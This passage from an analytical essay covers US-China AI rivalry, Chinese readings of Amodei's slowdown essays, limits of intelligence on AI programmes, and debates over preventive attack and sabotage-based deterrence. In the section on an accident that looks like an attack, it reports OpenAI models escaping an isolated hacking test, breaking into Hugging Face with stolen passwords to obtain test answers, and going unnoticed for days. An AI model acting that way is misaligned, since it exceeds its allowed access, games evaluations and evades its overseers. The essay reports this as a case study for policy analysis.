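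The closest Chinese acknowledgement of how threatening China looks was a 14 September editorial in China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editors suggested that the executives' proposals showed that Washington sees Chinese AI as an existential threat. They used this to criticise Washington's attitude and to argue for cooperation on shared risks.

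Public silence is weak evidence of what officials understand in private. An American official who conceded that China had reason to be afraid would invite accusations of weakness, and a Chinese official who conceded that Americans were sincerely afraid would come close to endorsing the "China threat" theory that Beijing has spent decades denying. Still, Reagan raised the Soviet objection in the speech that launched his programme, and nobody of similar rank in either country seems to have done the same for AI.

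### How Chinese editors read Amodei's essays

In September 2026 an American executive publicly explained why he feared a Chinese lead in AI, and Chinese editors and experts had to decide how to interpret his explanation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

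He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic took this on at once. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also insisted that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime. He supported restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

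Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China when both are moving at normal speed. If American companies work at half speed for a year while China continues at normal speed, they make six months' progress to China's 12, and the lead shrinks to six months. If American restrictions also cut China to half speed, the lead stays at 12 months. If they cut China to a quarter of normal speed, it makes only three months' progress and the lead grows to 15.

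Amodei thought the restrictions made a slowdown safe, but his argument went beyond preserving America's lead. He wrote, in a sentence that Chinese journalists seized on, that the measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, which is the last case in the example. The Chinese charge that he wanted containment therefore had some basis in his own words.

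The Global Times, a tabloid under the party's *People's Daily*, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and described it as a plan to strangle China's AI first and negotiate afterwards. That overstates his position. He listed cooperation with authoritarian governments last, but said the steps need not come strictly in order. When OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk supported the proposal, China Daily called their support a "coordinated play". It compared their proposed cooperation to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

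Other Chinese commentators suggested a commercial motive. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain political importance and higher valuations when people think AI will decide the fate of nations. A few months earlier, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had similarly attributed an Anthropic policy paper to anxiety about competition.

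These explanations are reasonable, and some Americans offered them too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and restrictions on Chinese rivals would help it. But none of the three experts the Global Times interviewed suggested that Amodei might also be sincerely afraid of a Chinese lead. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, came closest when he said that some American officials shared Amodei's position, but he called their claims of a Chinese threat "groundless".

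Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Chinese analysts find this sincerity hard to believe. They study balance sheets and polls to explain what Americans do, and many suspect a coordinated plot against China. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei simply believes democracies must stay ahead in a technology that could multiply national power. The man was baffled and asked whether that was all.

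Chinese officials agreed with Amodei about some of the dangers. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that a Chinese standards body warned, in a new safety framework published on 14 September, that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement". This was one of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down. Chinese readers could therefore accept what he said about the technology while rejecting what he said about China.

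Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, after Anthropic had gone public. He wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and proposed laws that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a better one. But he also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. No Chinese editorial on the second essay seems to have drawn as much attention as the September ones, so it is too early to tell whether an actual delay has changed any minds in Beijing.

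### When a company speaks for its country

In his 1976 book, Jervis also argued that people overestimate how united and coordinated other governments are. They know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own side's decisions but see only the results of the other side's. This mistake is easier to make when private companies are involved, because outsiders may not know which company statements have official backing.

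Chinese observers have reasons to connect American AI companies with the state. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive who had worked in the Biden White House, told a Senate committee that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". Anthropic refuses to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. It has also written about the "tools for AI dominance", a phrase much like Trump's.

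The government can also tell such companies what to do. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), an article in China Daily, describes how the United States demanded that Anthropic stop foreigners from using two of its best models, and how Anthropic responded by taking them offline for everyone. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic speaks and acts for Washington.

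Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China to Washington. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

A Chinese analyst who assumed that Amodei's September essay represented the American government's views would have been right about its chip policy but wrong to expect a slowdown. Trump rejected the slowdown within days, but in November his administration restricted Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that Amodei had asked it to close. Chinese analysts do sometimes separate the company from the government. A Fudan University analysis placed Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 within a wider Washington debate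 about preserving American dominance, and noted that the government was still willing to approve some chip sales.

Western writers make similar mistakes about China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" in response to Amodei's essay, treating a personal blog post as White House policy. But the Global Times article shows that the ministry made the accusation days before the essay appeared, in reply to American agencies' claims that Chinese companies were engaged in distillation. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, although it came from the Global Times's editors.

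Americans could easily mistake another Chinese statement from the same week for the party's view. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but notes that several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, followed with sympathetic coverage. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. The post is good evidence that one Chinese researcher is afraid of American AI, but it doesn't show much about the party's view.

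Liu's argument is close to Amodei's. Each thinks the most powerful AI must not belong to people he distrusts, and each works for a company trying to build it.

### What experts think the other side fears

No published survey seems to have measured what American and Chinese experts think the other side fears from AI. Jervis could cite a poll of American officers' views of Soviet motives, but polls on AI mostly cover people's own worries. It would be useful to ask specialists in each country how threatened they feel, then have them guess how specialists in the other country answered. Comparing the guesses with the answers would show how well each side understands how threatened the other feels.

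Without such a survey, the evidence is mostly commentary. Several American writers think China is not very afraid. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not be so relaxed about trailing by a year or two. After the September essay, Hanania wondered in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* why a government so quick to suppress potential harms was not already slowing AI research.

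They may be right about the present, because Chinese leaders probably do not yet expect an American superintelligence to end the party's rule. But Americans who learn that China is calm today may plan as though it will stay calm. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Americans who argue for a bigger lead seldom address this question.

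People who talk to both sides find more agreement than the editorials suggest. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, said in a report carried by Channel NewsAsia that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ in how they frame and rank them. But that agreement is about what AI might do, and experts can share it without knowing how the other country sees their own government's programme.

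A move meant to reassure a rival can alarm it instead. In a US military-funded crisis simulation from the 2010s, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure the Chinese team. One of the organisers recalls in War on the Rocks that the Chinese participants became deeply alarmed, because they thought the carrier could now attack from where it was harder to hit. In a real crisis, the Americans might have seen only the Chinese military's response, without learning what had prompted it.

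## How could a state misjudge a rival's AI programme?

Even a government that knows how alarming its own AI looks abroad can imagine a breakthrough by its rival or miss a real one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and start sabotaging its data centres, when Beijing was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would have superintelligence before Washington reacted.

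A government is likely to miss a breakthrough if the rival hides it or if analysts think the rival is too backward to achieve it. False alarms usually start with ordinary activity that resembles a secret project, and they spread more easily when someone benefits from them. Trying harder to avoid one error makes the other more likely. An agency that reports every suspicious data centre will seldom miss a breakthrough but will often raise false alarms. If it waits for proof, it may learn of a breakthrough too late.

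### What an intelligence service can see

Large buildings are the easiest part of an AI programme to observe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These limits come from a single public study. Its computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better.

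Sales records help show who owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies, but it has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. For another 1.1 million, it knows only that the owners are Chinese. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be truly unaccounted for. They cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site with close to 100,000 would be hard to hide.

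Electricity use is another clue. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. A state could hide that from anyone watching the grid by generating its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more. Chips also get about 1.6 times more efficient each year, so after two years the same computing would need only about 50 megawatts. Even a visible load might not be a data centre, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that patterns in a data centre's power use may show whether it is developing AI or serving customers, but an observer would need detailed measurements from inside the site. Developers can also spread training over many small sites, though Baker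 and colleagues think informants would still be useful because the network would need many accomplices.

Informants can also report on hiring, or on researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Arnold thinks this is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security and China's own counterintelligence services face few legal restrictions. American analysts have the advantage that they can download and test the many models Chinese companies publish, though this shows them only what the companies chose to release.

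### What stays hidden

Unreleased models are much harder to assess. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype the company never intended to release, and outsiders learned about it only because of the break-in. A spy who stole a model's files could test the model but would still not know whether a better one was in training.

Satellites can't photograph new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Arnold quotes a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". Their surprise is good evidence that an intelligence service can miss important progress. But DeepSeek was catching up with American companies, so the episode doesn't show that a country could reach superintelligence without building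 large data centres.

Intentions are the hardest to judge, because chips have both civilian and military uses, and a government may not have decided how it will use its own. Analysts also struggle to compare models whose abilities they know. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who was ahead.

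### The dispute over observability

These limits matter most for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter bids for AI dominance with the threat of sabotage. It works only if rivals recognise a bid in time, and Arnold gives four reasons why they may not. Chips and data centres are imperfect measures of progress. A breakthrough could come faster than an agency can collect and interpret evidence. Development may be spread across many laboratories and sites. And the spying itself could cause a confrontation, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its secrets too.

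Arnold expects uncertainty to push both sides towards striking early. Each would fear that the other was about to attack, and might decide that a mistaken attack was less dangerous than waiting.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They think a state is less likely to panic if it can respond in small steps and has discussed its limits with its rival beforehand. They also want states to agree on ways to check each other's data centres.

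They dispute Arnold's assumption about speed as well, writing that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to react. They also argue that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground. The satellite evidence supports this, at least while the best models need enormous sites.

Their argument is weaker on what they most want to deter, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A laboratory could start one in a building that rivals had watched for years, using the chips already there. Developers already rely heavily on AI for coding, so they might move to full automation gradually, and even their own staff might disagree about when they had reached it.

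The threat of sabotage also gives a state more reason to hide its work. Arnold expects a leading state to spread false information that makes it look further behind. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival protects its programme against sabotage and refuses demands for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. But a peaceful government that feared sabotage would have reason to do the same.

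Some RAND analysts propose ways to reduce the harm from such mistakes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A government that expected to withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to act on an ambiguous satellite picture. Resilience would reassure it less if it believed that the first superintelligence could overcome any defence.

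### How far should one sighting change a belief?

Suppose an American agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China is close to a breakout, meaning a rapid advance to superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. The agency watches for an indicator, such as a leading laboratory suddenly moving most of its chips from serving customers to research. Suppose also that this indicator appears 80 per cent of the time when a breakout is coming and 15 per cent of the time when it is not.

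Out of 2,000 such situations, a breakout is coming in 100, and the agency sees the indicator in 80 of those. It also sees the indicator in 285 of the other 1,900. A breakout is coming in only 80 of the 365 cases with a sighting, so one sighting should raise the agency's belief in a coming breakout from 5 per cent to about 22 per cent.

A second sighting, independent of the first, would occur in 64 of the 80 real cases and in about 43 of the 285 false ones. If the agency gets one, the chance of a breakout is now 64 out of 107, or about 60 per cent.

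But if both reports come from the same engineer, the second adds almost nothing. Even with a 10 per cent chance that the second report is independent, the two together justify a belief of only about 23 per cent.

| What the agency has | Chance that a breakout is coming |
|---|---|
| It looked and saw nothing | 1% |
| One sighting | 22% |
| Two reports, the second very probably a copy of the first | 23% |
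| Two independent sightings | 60% |

If leaders had decided to attack once the estimated chance of a breakout passed 50 per cent, an agency that mistook copied reports for independent ones could lead them to start a war over a breakout that was probably not coming. Reports gathered by different methods are not necessarily independent either. A satellite and an informant might both detect a laboratory's preparations for an ordinary product launch, and the agency would then count one innocent event twice.

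Concealment makes the evidence less useful whether or not the agency sees the indicator. If the rival's secrecy cut the chance of seeing it before a breakout from 80 per cent to 30, a sighting would raise the agency's estimate of the chance of a breakout only to about 10 per cent, and seeing nothing would lower it only to about 4 per cent.

### How reports become distorted

Military planners prepare for bad outcomes because missing a real threat could be disastrous. This is a good reason to prepare for an unlikely breakout, but not to think it more likely. Planners who ignore innocent explanations also overestimate the chance of a breakout. If they assume that the indicator appears only 5 per cent of the time when there is no breakout, instead of 15 per cent, one sighting raises their estimate of that chance to 46 per cent.

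Company publicity adds to the alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja cite OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, and argue that states cannot rest their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong. That is a good reason to watch the companies, but executives also say such things to attract investors and win political support. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. A foreign analyst might mistake Altman's prediction, a news story about it and a senator's speech quoting it for three independent pieces of evidence.

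Subordinates may also tell leaders what they want to hear, as KGB officers did when they sent Moscow warnings of a nuclear attack that they did not believe themselves. If officers in the invented example report the indicator half the time when they have not seen it, one report justifies only about 8 per cent confidence in a breakthrough, but a leader who trusts them will still be 22 per cent confident. They may also hide a real breakthrough if the leader wants to hear that the rival is far behind.

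Disinformation can make a rival look weaker or stronger than it is. A state that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress, while a state that is behind may exaggerate its progress to deter an attack or gain prestige. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might be confident in a confrontation because it doesn't know that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its systems.

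### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American analysts greatly overestimated the Soviet missile programme. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the first satellite, before the United States had done either. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the scare to the impression these events made on analysts, politicians and the public.

The U.S. Intelligence Board's joint estimate for 1959, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. For mid-1963 the majority expected 350 to 450, while Air Force intelligence expected 640.

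The forecast rested partly on calculations of how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to deter the United States and to strike American forces first. The analysts saw no sign of a crash programme, but they assumed that Soviet leaders would build roughly what the calculations suggested. An analyst could make the same mistake with AI by calculating how much computing power China would need to race for superintelligence and assuming that it must be building that much.

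Evidence against the forecast appeared in April 1960, when a working group under an Army intelligence officer concluded that the Soviet test range at Tyuratam was the only working ICBM site. A spy satellite returned its first photographs that August, but Day's *Of myths and missiles* explains that definitive proof that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of missiles came only in late 1961.

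By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Air Force intelligence still believed there had been about 50 that summer, partly because Moscow's foreign policy was aggressive. That is evidence of Moscow's intentions, but weak evidence of how many launchers it had.

American analysts later concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers at one site, according to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The earlier forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, leaving aside the pads at the test range. The first missile was cumbersome, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build very few and wait for a better one. The American forecasters had not expected a rival to accept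 being so weak for several years.

Soviet propaganda encouraged the mistake with claims about missiles that did not exist. But British analysts, who worked from much the same raw intelligence, were more accurate about ICBMs because they made different assumptions. They were less accurate about shorter-range missiles, so their assumptions were not better in general.

### Iraq's supposed weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. President George W. Bush's WMD Commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

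The agencies had learned little since United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the CIA had recruited Iraq's foreign minister as a source, and that he and Iraqi scientists whom the agency secretly approached denied that the weapons existed. Exiles said that they did exist. Analysts had reason to doubt the denials, since Iraq had lied before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme more advanced than American intelligence had realised. Because the agencies had underestimated Iraq once, they were slow to accept that it had given up its weapons.

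American intelligence agencies also counted one source many times. Nearly all their information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from him. The WMD Commission found that the president's daily briefings used information from a known fabricator and often failed to explain how uncertain their judgements were. A president reading such briefings every morning could easily think that the evidence was growing.

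It is less clear whether analysts told the government what it wanted to hear. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the change between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove", that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies. Analysts told the commission that political pressure had never changed their conclusions. But they could have known what the White House believed without being given an order.

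Saddam Hussein made it easier for the United States to misjudge Iraq's weapons programmes. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. A country that was badly behind in AI might also refuse inspections to hide its weakness, so secrecy is not proof of a dangerous programme, though Hendrycks and Khoja come close to treating it that way.

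### An accident that looks like an attack

A government can be right that something has happened and still be wrong about who did it or why. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intruder that had stolen passwords and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. After using AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, investigators could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it used or who had launched it.

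Hugging Face publicly disclosed a breach of its systems, and five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) said the models had been taking an internal test of hacking skills. They escaped from an isolated test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in to get them.

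They used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws, and took over an account on another service to relay their traffic. A state's hackers might have done all of this with a different motive, and investigators could not have identified the motive from Hugging Face's records alone.

OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity internally. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said the hack went on for days without the company noticing. If they are right, OpenAI could not have warned anyone at the time, because it did not know what its own models were doing.

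Hugging Face is an American company and had no reason to think that OpenAI was at war with it. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, and Chinese investigators had traced them to an American laboratory, the US government would have said that an AI had escaped during a test. Chinese officials might well have dismissed this as a cover story, particularly if they already saw the laboratory as an arm of the American state. Investigators who had given such an accident zero probability could not have reached the right answer, whatever the evidence.

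Since July 2026, governments have had good reason to consider whether an attack was an accident, but a state that attacks on purpose can now claim that its AI escaped. A state could also mistake a failure at home for foreign sabotage. If a Chinese training run collapsed because of a software fault, officials who expected American sabotage might blame Washington.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that their form of deterrence does not depend on identifying attackers, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a dangerous project no matter who the saboteur is. That may be true for a state deciding whether to start such a project. But a state that believes it has already been attacked still has to decide whom to blame, and it is more likely to blame its rival if both have been threatening sabotage.

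OpenAI made its explanation credible partly by disclosing details it could have withheld, including the existence of the unreleased prototype. A government whose secret model had caused the damage would have to reveal that model to show that the attack was an accident. Its rival might then believe the explanation, but would also learn that it had missed a more capable system.

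## When would fear lead to an attack?

Better intelligence would prevent some attacks, but not all. Even if two governments agreed about how strong each other's AI was and how fast it was improving, the one falling behind might still attack out of fear of what its rival might do later. The rival could promise restraint, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger. Scholars call this a commitment problem.

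In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon explained why states fight even though war is so costly that there is nearly always a settlement both sides would prefer. Sometimes they miss that settlement because they bluff about their strength, and sometimes because they cannot trust each other to stick to it. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power are especially dangerous, because the rising state cannot offer enough now to make up for what it will be able to take later.

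Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 10 units of wealth a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 10. One state is declining: it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20 per cent chance from next year. If it fights now, it can expect 50 (60 per cent of 100, minus 10) and its rival can expect 30, so both would do better by splitting the wealth 55 to 45. But from next year, fighting would bring the declining state only 8 (20 per cent of the remaining 90, minus 10), so its rival would have no reason to leave it more than that. The most the rival can hand over before the shift is this year's 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 18 to the declining state, while war now is worth 50, so it attacks even though both governments know all these numbers.

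Hendrycks and Khoja apply similar reasoning to AI. They write that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. But unlike the declining state in the example, a real government would have to guess whether its rival was about to become much stronger.

### When an attack would pay

A government deciding whether to attack would weigh the cost against the harm it expected to avoid. Let *s* be the chance that the attack works, *q* the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, and *t* the chance that the rival would then use it against the attacker. Let *L* be the loss if it did, and *C* the expected cost of attacking. An attack pays when

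s × q × t × L > C

The product of *q* and *t* is the same kind of probability as the 12 per cent that the chain of four beliefs produced.

With invented values of *s* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3, *t* = 0.4 and *L* = 100, the left side is 6, so an attack with an expected cost of 5 is worthwhile. If *t* falls to 0.2, the left side is 3 and the same attack is not worthwhile. The decision changes at *t* = 1/3, and near that value a small change in a government's view of its rival's intentions can determine whether it attacks.

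When one nuclear power attacks another, most of the attacker's expected loss comes from the risk of nuclear war. If a leader thinks nuclear war would be as bad as defeat by a superintelligent rival, both count as a loss of 100, and an expected loss of 5 means a 5 per cent chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. The attack in the example is worthwhile only if that chance is below 6 per cent. For a leader who thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as defeat, the limit is 3 per cent. Few leaders could be that confident that bombing a nuclear power's data centres wouldn't start a nuclear war, but they might be that confident about a cyberattack that looked like a fault.

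Karl Mueller of RAND, in Perry World House and RAND's collection, groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies. Protecting AI projects lowers *s*, threatening to respond raises *C*, and reassuring the rival lowers *t*. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would lower *L*. These measures can work against each other. Burying data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the rival may see it as a bid for dominance and raise its estimate of *q*.

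Mueller thinks deterrence depends less on the real pace of AI progress than on what leaders believe about it. The condition therefore describes how a leader might reason, and a leader who reasons correctly from bad information could still start an unnecessary war.

### What the condition leaves out

An attack can make the rival more hostile. Without an attack, the state in the example faces an expected loss of 12 (0.3 × 0.4 × 100). Suppose a failed attack makes the rival twice as likely to use its advantage, raising *t* from 0.4 to 0.8. The attack fails half the time, so the expected loss after attacking is also 12 (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 100). The attack doesn't reduce the expected loss, and the attacker still has to pay for it.

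The condition also assumes that a successful attack removes the danger permanently. But the rival can usually replace its data centres, and its researchers keep their knowledge. If half of successful attacks only delayed the rival's advantage, the benefit would fall from 6 to 3, unless the attacker used the extra time to catch up.

A government can often learn more by waiting. Attacking now gives the state in the example a net gain of 1 (6 minus 5). Suppose that in a year it will know for certain whether the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, but an attack will then have only a 40 per cent chance of success. The danger has a 30 per cent chance of proving real, in which case attacking would be worth 11 (0.4 × 0.4 × 100, minus 5). Waiting is therefore worth 3.3 on average (0.3 × 11), compared with 1 for attacking now. An immediate attack would be better only if a year's delay cut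 the chance of success to about 20 per cent or less.

This makes it especially dangerous for a government to believe that its chance to act is about to disappear. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AI might make the pressure to attack very strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unknown size.

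Fear of an accident strengthens the case for attacking. If a successful attack removed a 10 per cent chance that the rival would disastrously lose control of its AI, the left side of the condition would rise by 5 (0.5 × 0.1 × 100), to 11. But if the attacker then rushed its own programme, much of that risk would return.

Governments also have choices other than attack. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could and aim to put the technology to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

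National pride, as well as strategic calculation, can affect leaders' decisions. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* notes that pride can make leaders refuse to give up any sovereignty, or fear looking unpatriotic if they do, even when global coordination requires it.

### Who would attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways AGI might tempt states into war and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. It finds that states are relatively more likely to go to war to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Most writing about preventive attack is about the second case, with China trying to stop an American breakthrough.

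A state that already had AGI might have better cyberweapons and defences, so its attacks would be more likely to succeed and retaliation would hurt it less. Suppose *s* rises to 0.8 and *C* falls to 2. Even with *t* at 0.2, the left side of the attack condition is 4.8 and attacking is worthwhile. A weaker state with the same fear would not attack. If the United States keeps its lead, Beijing may therefore have more reason to expect an attack than Washington does, and an American government that sees itself as the likely victim could easily overlook this.

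The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma raised by the same research. Telling leaders how much AI could change the world might help them govern it, but leaders who believe AI could be that powerful may also be more willing to attack over it.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

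A war over Taiwan would make an attack on AI easier to choose. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and both sides would already be suffering many of the losses that come with fighting. If the war cut the extra losses from attacking data centres from 5 to 2, attacking would be the better choice even with *t* at 0.2. Delaney similarly thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. A state could launch such an attack even if it had never considered starting a war over AI.

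### Deterring superintelligence with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear behind preventive attacks could be made useful, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The possible responses to a bid for AI dominance escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A rival would try the milder responses first to give the developer time to stop.

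The proposal depends on keeping AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. They want states to build large data centres far from cities and to agree not to fortify them. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers. They estimate an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

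Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which halts its project to avoid sabotage loses as much as one that carries on and is sabotaged. If sabotage worked half the time, a state that carried on would have an even chance of keeping its project, while a state that halted would have no chance. David Abecassis of MIRI also argues that sabotage would not harm a determined state enough to make it stop.

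Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would help even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated AI research. This is reasonable, but it lowers the aim from preventing superintelligence to slowing it. To make halting clearly better for the rival than being sabotaged, the saboteur would have to threaten something the rival would keep if it halted, such as its ports or power stations, and that threat would be much more likely to start a war.

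Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Wildeford and Delaney on sabotaging AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows which act will bring retaliation | A rival can advance in small steps, none of them clearly worth a war | Fully automated AI research is a clear enough line, and vague lines can also deter |
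| The victim sees the attack coming and knows who launched it | States may hide AI projects, and AI attacks may be hard to trace | Inspections would help, and the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is |
| The victim can still hit back | Nobody knows whether it could after an attack by advanced AI | Sabotage comes before the rival has superintelligence, so it doesn't rely on retaliation |
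| Retaliation is almost certain to work | Developers could rebuild or move their projects | The biggest data centres and the chip supply chain are easy targets for now |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape control | That is another reason to stop a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the danger | Governments have not yet accepted the idea | Norms change, and mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

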